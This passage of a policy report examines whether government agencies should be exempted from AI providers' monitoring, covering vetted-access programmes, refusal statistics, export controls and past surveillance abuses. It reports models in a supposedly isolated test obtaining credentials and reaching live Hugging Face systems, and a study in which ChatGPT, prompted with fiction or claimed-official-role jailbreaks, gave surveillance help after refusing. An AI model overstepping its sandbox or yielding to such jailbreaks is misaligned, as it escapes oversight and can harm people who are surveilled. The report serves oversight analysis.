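OpenAI's equivalent, first called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of a programme called Daybreak. Its lower level, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders the ordinary models with looser automated safeguards, while Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form requires applicants to state whether they are a government body or working for one. Government status doesn't seem to have made vetting easier. In April a source told Axios that government applicants went through the same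 vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026).

The additional terms for governments are in some ways stricter than the ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* limits government users to defensive work that supports an approved mission, a government system or protected infrastructure, and prohibits offensive operations. Contractors may use the access only for that work. The one clear concession is that a government body doesn't have to cover OpenAI's legal costs if the law bars it from agreeing to do so. OpenAI can suspend any customer's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. An American national-security agency might struggle to reconcile that clause with the White House's June memorandum on supplier shut-offs.

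These terms also exclude most detective work. Getting into a suspect's laptop under a warrant is lawful, but it isn't defensive cybersecurity, so a forensic examiner apparently can't get the cookie tool for that purpose under these terms. OpenAI's plans are broader than its current terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* describes an April roadmap in which OpenAI promised access for defenders at every level of government, including those protecting public health systems, emergency management and benefits delivery. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI later committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services, including local government.

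Biologists have separate programmes. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after reviewing factors such as their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

Anthropic's most restricted access began with Mythos Preview, a model the company withheld from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Glasswing soon grew to about 200 groups, with new members from 15 countries in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*.

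Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* says the Pentagon has confirmed that it uses Mythos to find and patch flaws in US government systems. According to the article, Anthropic had restricted whom Mythos users could tell about the flaws they found. Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that nobody should be contractually barred from warning others, and Anthropic then allowed users to tell other companies, government agencies, journalists and the public. A national cybersecurity agency exists partly to issue such warnings, so the original restriction might have been a bigger problem for it than any logging of its use.

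xAI has published an intention along these lines. Its 2025 risk management framework said that the full functionality of a future Grok model could be reserved for trusted parties, partners and government agencies. The clause names governments as a trusted group, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's programme does, but it is only a possibility that xAI might take up. Such wording is common. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that most used phrases like "may consider" for significant actions.

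### What approval changes

OpenAI measured the effect on refusals for security work by writing a set of requests for advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together, and counting how often each model completed them. The percentages come from its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), and the last column applies them to 200 such requests.

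| Model and access | Requests completed | Out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% | about 115 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% | 190 |

Daybreak Blue removes the automated safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests but leaves the model's training unchanged, and on this test it answered only one more request in 200. Nearly all the refusals therefore came from the model itself. An agency exempted only from the safeguards would have gained almost nothing for this kind of work. It would have needed a differently trained model, which is a refusal exemption.

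The test covers only requests that the public model almost always declines, so it doesn't show how often that model blocks an agency's everyday work. OpenAI still recommends Blue as the starting point for most defenders. A model that refuses less also isn't always better at the job. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports.

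The public may be missing less in science generally. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards. So a climate scientist at a public agency would gain little from vetted access. A virologist might gain a great deal, but a score averaged over many sciences can't show that.

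### Needing the capability and needing to be unwatched

These cases show that public agencies sometimes need a model that refuses less. That need doesn't imply that the provider should stop monitoring them, though agencies and their supporters can easily conclude that it does. The virologist's need shows that the refusal was wrong, but it doesn't reduce the risk from dishonest colleagues, stolen passwords and runaway AI agents, which monitoring is meant to catch.

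If anything, wider access makes monitoring more important. In the earlier example of the 40 protesters, the model's training was the only safeguard left after the provider stopped monitoring. That safeguard is much weaker in GPT-5.6-Cyber, which complies with 95% of requests that the public model nearly always declines. An agency with both that model and a monitoring exemption would have very little to stop a dishonest analyst from producing a working attack.

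The risk exists even when the people involved are honest. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, running with reduced safeguards in a test it believed was isolated, had obtained credentials and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Vetting can't replace monitoring, because it happens only at the start. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) bases its proposed checks for AI tools used in biology on those of banks, which verify customers' identities and then keep watching for suspicious patterns. The paper argues that monitoring is needed to detect gradual misuse, and identity checks to establish who was responsible. For example, a police malware analyst might spend March studying a real sample from a case, ask in April how it could have avoided detection, and in May have the model improve it. The analyst's identity and employer would be the same throughout,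 so only the sequence of requests would reveal the change.

Accepting monitoring can help an agency get access to a dangerous capability, because a provider that can see how people use the capability can open it to more of them. Anthropic's program, for example, requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. An agency that refuses all monitoring may also give up the capability it asked for.

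One serious reply from agencies is that investigations depend on secrecy. A trafficking inquiry may contain the names of victims who are still in the traffickers' hands, and a careless or corrupt employee at the provider could get one of them killed. Another is that the log reveals targets. When an intelligence agency asks about a piece of malware, it discloses that it has found the intrusion, which the state behind the attack would pay well to know. Logs of network defence work may be even more sensitive, because they list unpatched holes in the agency's systems. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel (the core) of one popular operating system. Thirty days of records from similar work would be very useful to an attacker.

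The third reply is that provider staff without security clearances cannot legally read classified material, and similar rules can apply to ordinary police files. Anthropic heard much the same from private customers who handle privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. They accepted human review of the flags but wanted their own staff, already cleared for the material, to do it. Customer-held logs make this possible, but they also let the agency's own staff decide what to do about each alert.

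All three replies are good reasons to control where records are stored, how long they are kept and who can open them. The records should still exist, because the agency also needs its own in case an analyst does something wrong. The replies apply only to particular files, so they don't justify exempting everyone in a department.

A government could make a better argument from consistency. Until customer-held logs are ready, Anthropic lets eligible members of its cyber program who already have zero data retention keep it, even for Mythos 5.2. If a bank can use the strongest hacking model without the provider keeping a record, a police force may fairly ask why its secrets deserve less protection. Anthropic could answer that the arrangement is temporary and that police, unlike banks, can arrest people. But it can hardly claim that it always keeps records when it provides these capabilities.

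### When a government decides who else gets access

The US government applies for restricted models like other customers, but it increasingly has a say in which other customers get them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has been expanding Glasswing alongside US government partners. Anthropic also partnered with the government to set up Mythos access for life scientists.

The government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

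The government's letter gave no details of its concern. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials believed that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small, but if its description is right, the government treated the kind of request its own network defenders make every day as an attack. Officials seem to have had the same difficulty as a classifier in distinguishing attacks from defensive work.

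Anthropic defended the model partly by citing its monitoring. It wrote that it expected people to find some jailbreaks and relied on its retained logs to catch them. The government had reason to want that monitoring to work on everyone else, even as it sought contracts that would limit a provider's control over the government's own use.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, the Commerce Department let certain "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again on June 26, then withdrew the directive altogether on June 30. DIGIT reported that Anthropic then prepared to restore Fable worldwide. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how another developer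 had meanwhile released its new models first to a small group whose names it shared with the government, at the government's request.

The legal basis was shaky, because Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, isn't an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it had none. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented, and an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

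The order applied to foreign agencies regardless of whether they needed the models. Woodward and Rogoyski write that government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. They conclude that such access is a privilege the producing state can revoke in days. A European health ministry could pass all of Anthropic's checks and still lose access to the model because of a US government decision.

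Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a hedge. These models are less capable than the best closed ones. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious level of exploit on any of 41 recent flaws in a browser component, while the best closed models reached it on about 20. A ministry that ran Kimi on its own computers would be safe from an American export order, but no provider would be watching for a stolen login.

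## How have governments misused tools that no outsider was watching?

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has to police itself. Governments have largely policed their own use of databases, wiretaps and spyware for decades, and enough abuses have come out to show how they tend to happen. There is much less evidence about AI, which most agencies have had for only a few years.

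### Officials looking up people they know

Police databases hold home addresses, vehicle records and criminal histories, and an officer can usually search them without asking anyone. In 2016 the Associated Press collected disciplinary records from US states and large police departments. It found more than 325 cases of database misuse between 2013 and 2015 that ended in a firing, suspension or resignation, and over 250 that ended in milder discipline. Officers had looked up former partners, women they found attractive and, in Miami, a journalist who had criticised their department. In Britain, the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained records showing that more than 800 police employees had looked up personal information without a policing purpose between 2011 and 2015.

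These systems usually log each search, but the logs don't help if nobody reads them. In Minnesota, former officer Anne Rasmusson became suspicious and asked the state who had been viewing her driver's-licence record. About 100 officers from 18 agencies had opened it some 425 times over several years. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used licence-plate cameras to track his former girlfriend and her new partner 228 times in about four months. The system recorded every search, but the chief was responsible for enforcing the rules he broke. He resigned, and the state later revoked his police certification.

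The NSA gives its staff much more power than a town police force does and audits them more closely. In a letter to a senator, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) listed 12 confirmed cases since 2003 of employees deliberately misusing the agency's interception systems. Most had spied on a current or former partner or someone they had met socially.

| How the case came to light | Cases | Example |
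|---|---|---|
| Audit of searches | 4 | A service member searched for a former girlfriend's six email addresses on his first day with access; an audit found it four days later |
| Polygraph test or the employee's own admission | 5 | An employee admitted in 2011 to looking up his girlfriend's phone in 2004 |
| A victim's suspicion | 1 | An employee listened to the calls of women he had no valid reason to target, from about 1998 to 2003 |
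| Discovery by the agency, method not stated | 2 | An employee targeted three foreign women between 2001 and 2003 |

In all four audit cases, the inspector general heard about the misuse in the year it happened. Abuses that the audits missed could stay hidden much longer, until a polygraph test revealed them or the employee confessed out of guilt. A technical safeguard also blocked one search. The employee who looked up his girlfriend also tried his own home number, which the system rejected because it belonged to an American.

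The consequences were light. Seven of the 12 employees retired or resigned before the agency could discipline them. The NSA or another agency referred at least six cases to the Justice Department, and the letter mentions no prosecutions. Twelve cases in more than ten years is few for an agency of the NSA's size, which could mean that misuse was rare or that the audits missed most of it.

### The FBI's searches of Section 702 data

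An employee who spies on a girlfriend knows it is forbidden, but when a whole institution gets a rule wrong, colleagues have less reason to report each other because they are all doing the same thing.

Section 702 of the US foreign-intelligence law lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The collection includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans, and the FBI can search it using, for example, an American's email address. Before searching, an analyst must have a specific factual basis for believing the search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

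The FBI broke that standard about 278,000 times, according to an April 2022 opinion of the secret court that supervises the programme. The Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported that the people searched for included crime victims, suspects in the January 6 Capitol riot and people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd. Lawfare's *FISA Court's Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* adds that in several cases analysts didn't know precisely what they were looking for. One analyst ran a single search on more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying the campaign was a target of foreign influence. Justice Department lawyers found that only eight of the identifiers in the search had strong enough foreign ties, according to a passage of the opinion quoted by the Cato Institute.

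The violations continued for years even though the government had its own overseers. A 2018 law required the FBI to get a court's approval before reading the results of certain searches made purely for domestic law enforcement. The FBI never asked, because its software let staff see the results anyway, according to Just Security's account of an earlier court opinion. In October 2021 the court extended its annual review to get more information about the violations, according to *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection*, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The court ruled six months later, but the public couldn't read the ruling until May 2023. In the meantime the FBI had improperly searched for a US senator, a state senator and a judge who had complained to it about a local police chief, according to a statement carried by Common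 Dreams.

The FBI blamed a misunderstanding with Justice Department lawyers and said it had fixed the problem. There is good evidence that its compliance improved. After reforms in 2021 and 2022, its internal auditors found that 96% of searches followed the rules, up 14 percentage points, according to HSToday. In 2024 Congress wrote the main reforms into law, including a requirement that a supervisor or lawyer approve most searches for information about Americans. The Justice Department's inspector general then found that the widespread violations appeared to have stopped, according to Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025). But that review covered only one year, so the inspector general declined to call the problems "entirely in the past".

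By March 2026, the official compliance rate had reached 98.9% among searches that the Justice Department reviewed, according to ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The FBI's latest annual count was 7,413 searches for Americans, about a third more than the year before, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). If the compliance rate held for all 7,413 searches, about 80 were improper.

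Those figures cover only the searches that somebody counted. In August 2024 Justice Department overseers discovered that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff search the same data without recording a reason, getting approval or leaving anything to audit. The FBI shut it down in early 2025. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) summarises press reports that in March 2026 the court found, in a classified opinion, that the FBI was using another such tool and that the NSA and the CIA had similar ones. The Brennan Center campaigns for a warrant requirement, and outsiders can't yet check its account against the opinion. PCLOB, the US government's privacy board, thinks the 2024 reforms have helped but that it is too early to judge them fully.

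The state's own overseers found the abuse and forced the FBI to fix much of it, which is a point in favour of leaving oversight to them. But for some time they audited one route into the data while staff were using another. A company that ran the system might have had its own count of the searches to compare with the FBI's.

### Spyware sold on a promise

Antivirus companies mostly refused to take a government's word that its spyware was lawful, but the companies that make the spyware have to. NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone and read its messages. It sells Pegasus to state agencies that promise to use it only against terrorism and serious crime. NSO has said it can't see whom its customers target, although it can demand their logs when it investigates a complaint.

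Outsiders exposed most of the known abuse. In 2016 Ahmed Mansoor, a human-rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received suspicious text messages and sent them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab traced them to the spyware Pegasus. In 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers had used its app to target about 1,400 people with Pegasus.

Poland shows that such misuse can happen in a democracy with courts and elections. In December 2021, Citizen Lab reported that somebody had hacked the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, an opposition politician, 33 times in 2019, while he was running his party's election campaign. The hacking had stayed secret for two years. The full scale came out only in 2024, after voters had replaced the government, when the new justice minister disclosed that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some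 of those people were presumably real criminals.

NSO did sometimes enforce its terms. US court papers unsealed in 2024 show that it had cut off ten government customers for abusing Pegasus. But the total number of customers who abused it is unknown, so ten could be most of them or only a few.

Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, presented itself as the careful alternative and barred customers from targeting journalists and activists. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified about 90 users that Paragon's spyware had targeted them. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the Italian news site Fanpage, and Italian activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within weeks Paragon stopped supplying Italy, though the two sides disagree about who ended the contract.

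Italy's parliamentary intelligence committee investigated and concluded that the intelligence services had spied on the activists lawfully, with the required authorisation. It found no sign that the services had targeted Cancellato. Days later, Citizen Lab confirmed that Paragon's spyware had infected the phone of one of Cancellato's colleagues. The committee's findings did not establish who was responsible for that infection.

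The surveillance of the activists was legal in Italy but broke Paragon's terms as the press reported them. This matters for AI contracts because an "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted it. Paragon's logs were also stored on the customer's servers, much like the customer-held logs that AI companies are introducing. The parliamentary committee could read them to check the intelligence services, but Paragon could not read them to find out whether its customer had broken the contract.

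### When outsiders take over lawful access

In 2004 intruders planted software in Vodafone's Greek network and switched on a wiretapping function that the equipment maker, Ericsson, had built in for the police. They copied the calls of more than 100 people, including the prime minister, to a set of prepaid phones. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explained in a 2007 article, *The Athens Affair*, that Vodafone hadn't bought the companion software for managing wiretaps, which would have helped it notice unauthorised taps.

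The tapping lasted about seven months. Ericsson found the hostile code by chance while investigating why some text messages weren't arriving. Vodafone removed the code in March 2005, which stopped the tapping but also warned the intruders. The government told the public almost a year later.

Two decades later, hackers whom the United States links to the Chinese government broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. US officials call the group Salt Typhoon and have traced its activity back to at least 2019. The public learned of these intrusions only in autumn 2024. The hackers copied some of the companies' data on court-ordered wiretaps, stole call records in bulk, and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that their networks were clear, but it is hard to be sure that such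 intruders have gone.

These cases support arguments both for and against monitoring how governments use AI. The intruders in Athens used a powerful tool that left no independent record of what they did, and someone who stole a police login to an unmonitored AI system could do the same. But Salt Typhoon stole a record of whom the authorities were watching, and an AI provider's logs would be another such record that hackers could steal.

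### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The Microsoft case is the closest precedent for a large AI provider with a government customer. The servers of Israel's Unit 8200 could hold the phone calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep the calls of millions. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both organisations then built the unit a separate area in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This account comes from +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with The Guardian and Local Call that drew on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence.

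The sources said the unit used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza and arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked in the archive for an excuse. Other sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by detecting planned attacks. The system records nearly everyone, so both accounts could be true.

After employees protested, Microsoft reviewed its work for the Israeli military by interviewing dozens of staff and reading documents. Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it had found no evidence that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. It cautioned that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. But the phone calls were on Microsoft's own servers in the Netherlands, and Microsoft didn't see them because it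 had promised customers not to look at their content.

After the investigation appeared on August 6, Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, for a second review. The reviewers also worked from the company's own records, but this time they found support for parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information "we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Microsoft later wrote, in a reply published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, that some of the ministry's use had violated its terms.

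By then the project had been running for about three and a half years. Microsoft disabled the services in September, probably too late to affect the recordings, and the surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's services. Within days of the August article, the unit had apparently moved up to 8,000 terabytes of calls out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

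Microsoft might have been able to notice the surveillance earlier without listening to anyone's calls. The leaked documents suggest that by July 2025 it was storing 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, though some of the data belonged to other units. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio and that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Microsoft denies having known about the surveillance. It also had a motive not to ask, since it valued the partnership at hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to its internal documents.

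The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The Jerusalem Post reported a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. If the claim is true, Microsoft's headquarters lacked information that its own employees had.

The final report, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, appeared in June 2026 and left the findings unchanged. Microsoft promised stricter checks before it signs national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and an anonymous channel for staff concerns. It announced no new monitoring of what customers do. Access Now, a digital-rights group, complained that the company still hadn't disclosed which services it had suspended.

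Microsoft never examined the recordings, as The Decoder pointed out, but it found enough in its business records to justify a suspension. A provider could check such records routinely while learning little about what the customer keeps secret. Without the journalists' reporting, however, the records would have been ambiguous, because an invoice for storing 8,000 terabytes of phone calls looks much like one for 8,000 terabytes of drone video.

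### What is known about AI-assisted surveillance

Listening to 200 million hours of audio would take 100,000 full-time employees a year, at about 2,000 hours each. Until recently, the need for so many listeners protected most people from having their calls heard, even if an agency recorded them. Software that transcribes and sorts speech removes much of that protection. The OECD's *Microsoft Cloud and AI Tools Used in Israeli Mass Surveillance* (2025) classes the Unit 8200 case as an AI incident because the unit reportedly used AI to find threats in the calls. It is not publicly known how much of that analysis used Microsoft's AI services.

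China has gone further in automating surveillance. Its Integrated Joint Operations Platform reportedly links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and continually checks their behaviour for signs of "instability". In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that Chinese operators had used to debug code for a tool that searched social media for human-rights protests and was meant to send the results to Chinese authorities. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the tool and translate protest announcements. OpenAI could find and stop this because it had not exempted the accounts from monitoring.

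*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested how often ChatGPT itself would refuse to help with surveillance, using 110 requests on the public website between March and May 2026. The requests covered seven kinds of surveillance, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and inferring people's health or politics from their data. Half were in plain language, and half used jailbreak techniques, such as claiming to be writing fiction or citing an official role. Each request went into a new session without a login, and one person judged whether the answer gave substantive help.

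| Requests | Substantive help | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 33 of 55 | 60% |
| Plain language, with refused requests retried behind a jailbreak text | 41 of 55 | 75% |
| Jailbreak techniques | 40 of 55 | 73% |
| All requests, first attempt | 73 of 110 | 66% |

ChatGPT helped most often with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 cases) and least often with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). It helped with 12 of 17 requests to profile or locate individuals, which is what the analyst with the 40 protesters wanted. Sometimes it refused and then helped anyway. When asked for a government tool to suppress protests, for example, it declined to give instructions for identifying dissidents, then described how such a system would combine camera footage, phone records and social media to find the organisers.

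These percentages apply to Hussain's list of requests, not to ChatGPT's compliance in general. Hussain revised the list by trial and error against ChatGPT and deliberately included requests with innocent uses, such as designing a facial-recognition system with many cameras. A different judge might also have classified some answers differently. Two AI models that scored the same answers agreed with the human between 84.5% and 95.5% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. An established automated classifier counted 61.5% of the answers as harmful instead of 66%. OpenAI doesn't disclose which model version the website was using, and it has released new models since.

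The study also did not test the review of logs, the safeguard that matters most here, because each request came from a new anonymous session and OpenAI had no account history to analyse. It tested only refusals and immediate blocking. The results do suggest that trained refusals are a weak barrier to surveillance work, since much of that work reads like ordinary software engineering. If so, an agency with a monitoring exemption would still face refusals but would avoid log review, which is the more useful safeguard.

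### How far do these cases generalise?

These are all cases that somebody caught, so they can't show how common misuse is. Nobody knows what share of police lookups are improper or what share of Pegasus targets were legitimate. The FBI comes closest to having a rate, but its 98.9% figure leaves out unrecorded searches. The benefits are just as hard to measure. The privacy board calls Section 702 one of the country's most valuable intelligence tools, but the cases that would prove it are mostly classified.

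Government overseers did well in several of these cases. The NSA quickly caught four employees through audits, and Justice Department lawyers and a court uncovered the FBI's violations. An AI provider would probably have done worse at both tasks. It could have seen that the search for 19,000 donors was unusually large, but it wouldn't have known that only eight of the identifiers had a sufficient foreign connection.

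Those overseers were looking for staff who broke the agency's rules. They are much less likely to object to what the agency's leaders want. Sariel's project was official policy in Unit 8200, and Poland's government had bought Pegasus itself. Researchers, journalists and the people under surveillance exposed those programmes, often years after they began. An outside monitor would add most in cases like these, where the customer's own leaders are behind the misuse.

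A commercial provider may not be a good outside monitor, though. Microsoft stood to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from Unit 8200 and cleared the military in its first review. NSO's customers were its only source of income from Pegasus. The suppliers in these cases generally acted after someone else had publicized the abuse or complained about it, so a provider with access to the logs wouldn't necessarily use them.

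AI could be easier to monitor than the older tools, because users often state in a prompt what they want and why, while a database search for a former girlfriend looks the same as a search for a burglar. It could also be harder to monitor, because an AI agent can do in an afternoon what took Unit 8200 a large staff, so an abuse might be over before anyone reviews it. Nobody has yet publicly documented an agency abusing an exemption from an AI provider's monitoring. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the exemption would remove the records most likely to reveal it.

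## Who oversees government use of AI if the provider does not?

Auditors and courts caught some past abuses, and supporters of exemptions argue that this work belongs to public bodies. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Department of War's technology chief, objects to putting the US military's rules in one private company's hands. That is a strong argument about who should set the rules, but it doesn't make the provider's monitoring redundant. To replace that monitoring, a public body must be able to find out what an agency asks a model to do, early enough to matter, and then stop it, and few overseers can do all of that.

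| Overseer | What it can see | When it looks | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | What the agency puts in a warrant application, and evidence that comes out in a case | Before a search that needs a warrant; otherwise months or years later | A search, the use of evidence at trial, sometimes a whole programme |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of an agency's records | After a complaint, or in a planned audit | Nothing directly; they recommend changes and refer crimes to prosecutors |
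| Legislatures | What agencies disclose, or what a committee can force out of them | At hearings and budget votes, and after press reports | Funding and legal powers, by passing a law |
| Data-protection and intelligence commissioners | Files, logs and systems within their remit | At inspections; in Britain, also before a warrant takes effect | A warrant, or unlawful handling of data |
| Internal testing offices | How a system performs in tests, but not what its users later ask | Before deployment and at upgrades | Deployment, if the agency's leaders back them |

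### Who would notice the 40 profiles?

A judge hears about a use of AI beforehand only if the agency needs a warrant for it. American police generally need one to search a phone, but not to put records they already hold into a language model. The analyst with the 40 protesters was working from public posts and photographs, so no judge would see the request. A protester who wanted to sue would first have to learn that the profile existed. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Section 702 surveillance because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had intercepted their own messages.

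An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, could read a federal analyst's prompts if the agency had kept them and somebody had complained. But inspectors general can't order an agency to stop an activity. The secretary of defense can also block an inspector general's investigation to protect national security, but must tell Congress.

Few of the roughly 18,000 American police agencies have their own inspector. A city council controls the police budget, and around two dozen cities require the council's approval before the police acquire surveillance technology. Councillors wouldn't learn through either power that someone had profiled a protest group with a general-purpose chatbot the city bought for writing emails. Since January 2026, California has required police to keep the first AI-written draft of an official report, along with an audit trail, but the rule doesn't cover a profile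 that never becomes an official report.

### Cuts to the overseers

Several US oversight bodies have lost leaders, members or staff since January 2025. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general that month, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors general. Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board that reviews surveillance programmes, which left it without a quorum. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed nearly all the staff of its civil-rights office, which investigated complaints about immigration agents.

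The military's own checks have shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, which tests weapons independently of the officials who buy them, by about half, to 46 people. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth that he had also decimated the offices for preventing and investigating civilian deaths, which Congress had established in law. In June 2026 two senior Democrats on the intelligence committees warned Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, against large staff changes after reports of cuts in his office (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers warn acting DNI against workforce shakeup*).

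These bodies still exist, and a smaller office may sometimes do the same work. But the case for exempting an agency because public overseers are watching it depends on the overseers in place now.

### The White House rules for federal agencies

The main American rules on how agencies use AI come from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) applies only to federal agencies, so a city police department doesn't have to follow it. Its strictest requirements cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo lists many police uses as presumed high-impact, including identifying suspects, forecasting crime, monitoring social media and tracking people's locations.

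For a high-impact use, the agency must test the system before deployment and write an impact assessment. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then keep monitoring the system, train the people who operate it, and give the people it affects a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document all this, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

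Provider monitoring doesn't offer an appeal. If an immigration agency's model wrongly rates a man as dangerous, the provider's reviewer will probably never contact him, but the memo entitles him to ask an official to review the rating. He would first need to know that the agency had used AI.

The weakness is that the agency supervises itself. Its officials can decide in writing that a listed use isn't high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and can exempt a small pilot from the requirements. The officer has to report waivers to OMB within 30 days but doesn't need its permission. The phrase "principal basis" is also open to dispute, because a detective can say that the profile was only one thing he considered. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job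 applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026).

The memo doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies don't have to follow its requirements for high-impact AI. The FBI's intelligence branches are legally part of the intelligence community, so two FBI agents in the same building could be working under different rules.

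A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies so that contracts for language models include terms on political neutrality. The updated policies must also give staff a way to report answers that break the memo's principles, but this wasn't designed for complaints about what a colleague asked. The memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

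### What the public inventories leave out

Federal agencies must also publish yearly lists of their AI uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* traces this requirement to a 2020 order from the first Trump administration. The 2025 lists contain more than 3,000 uses.

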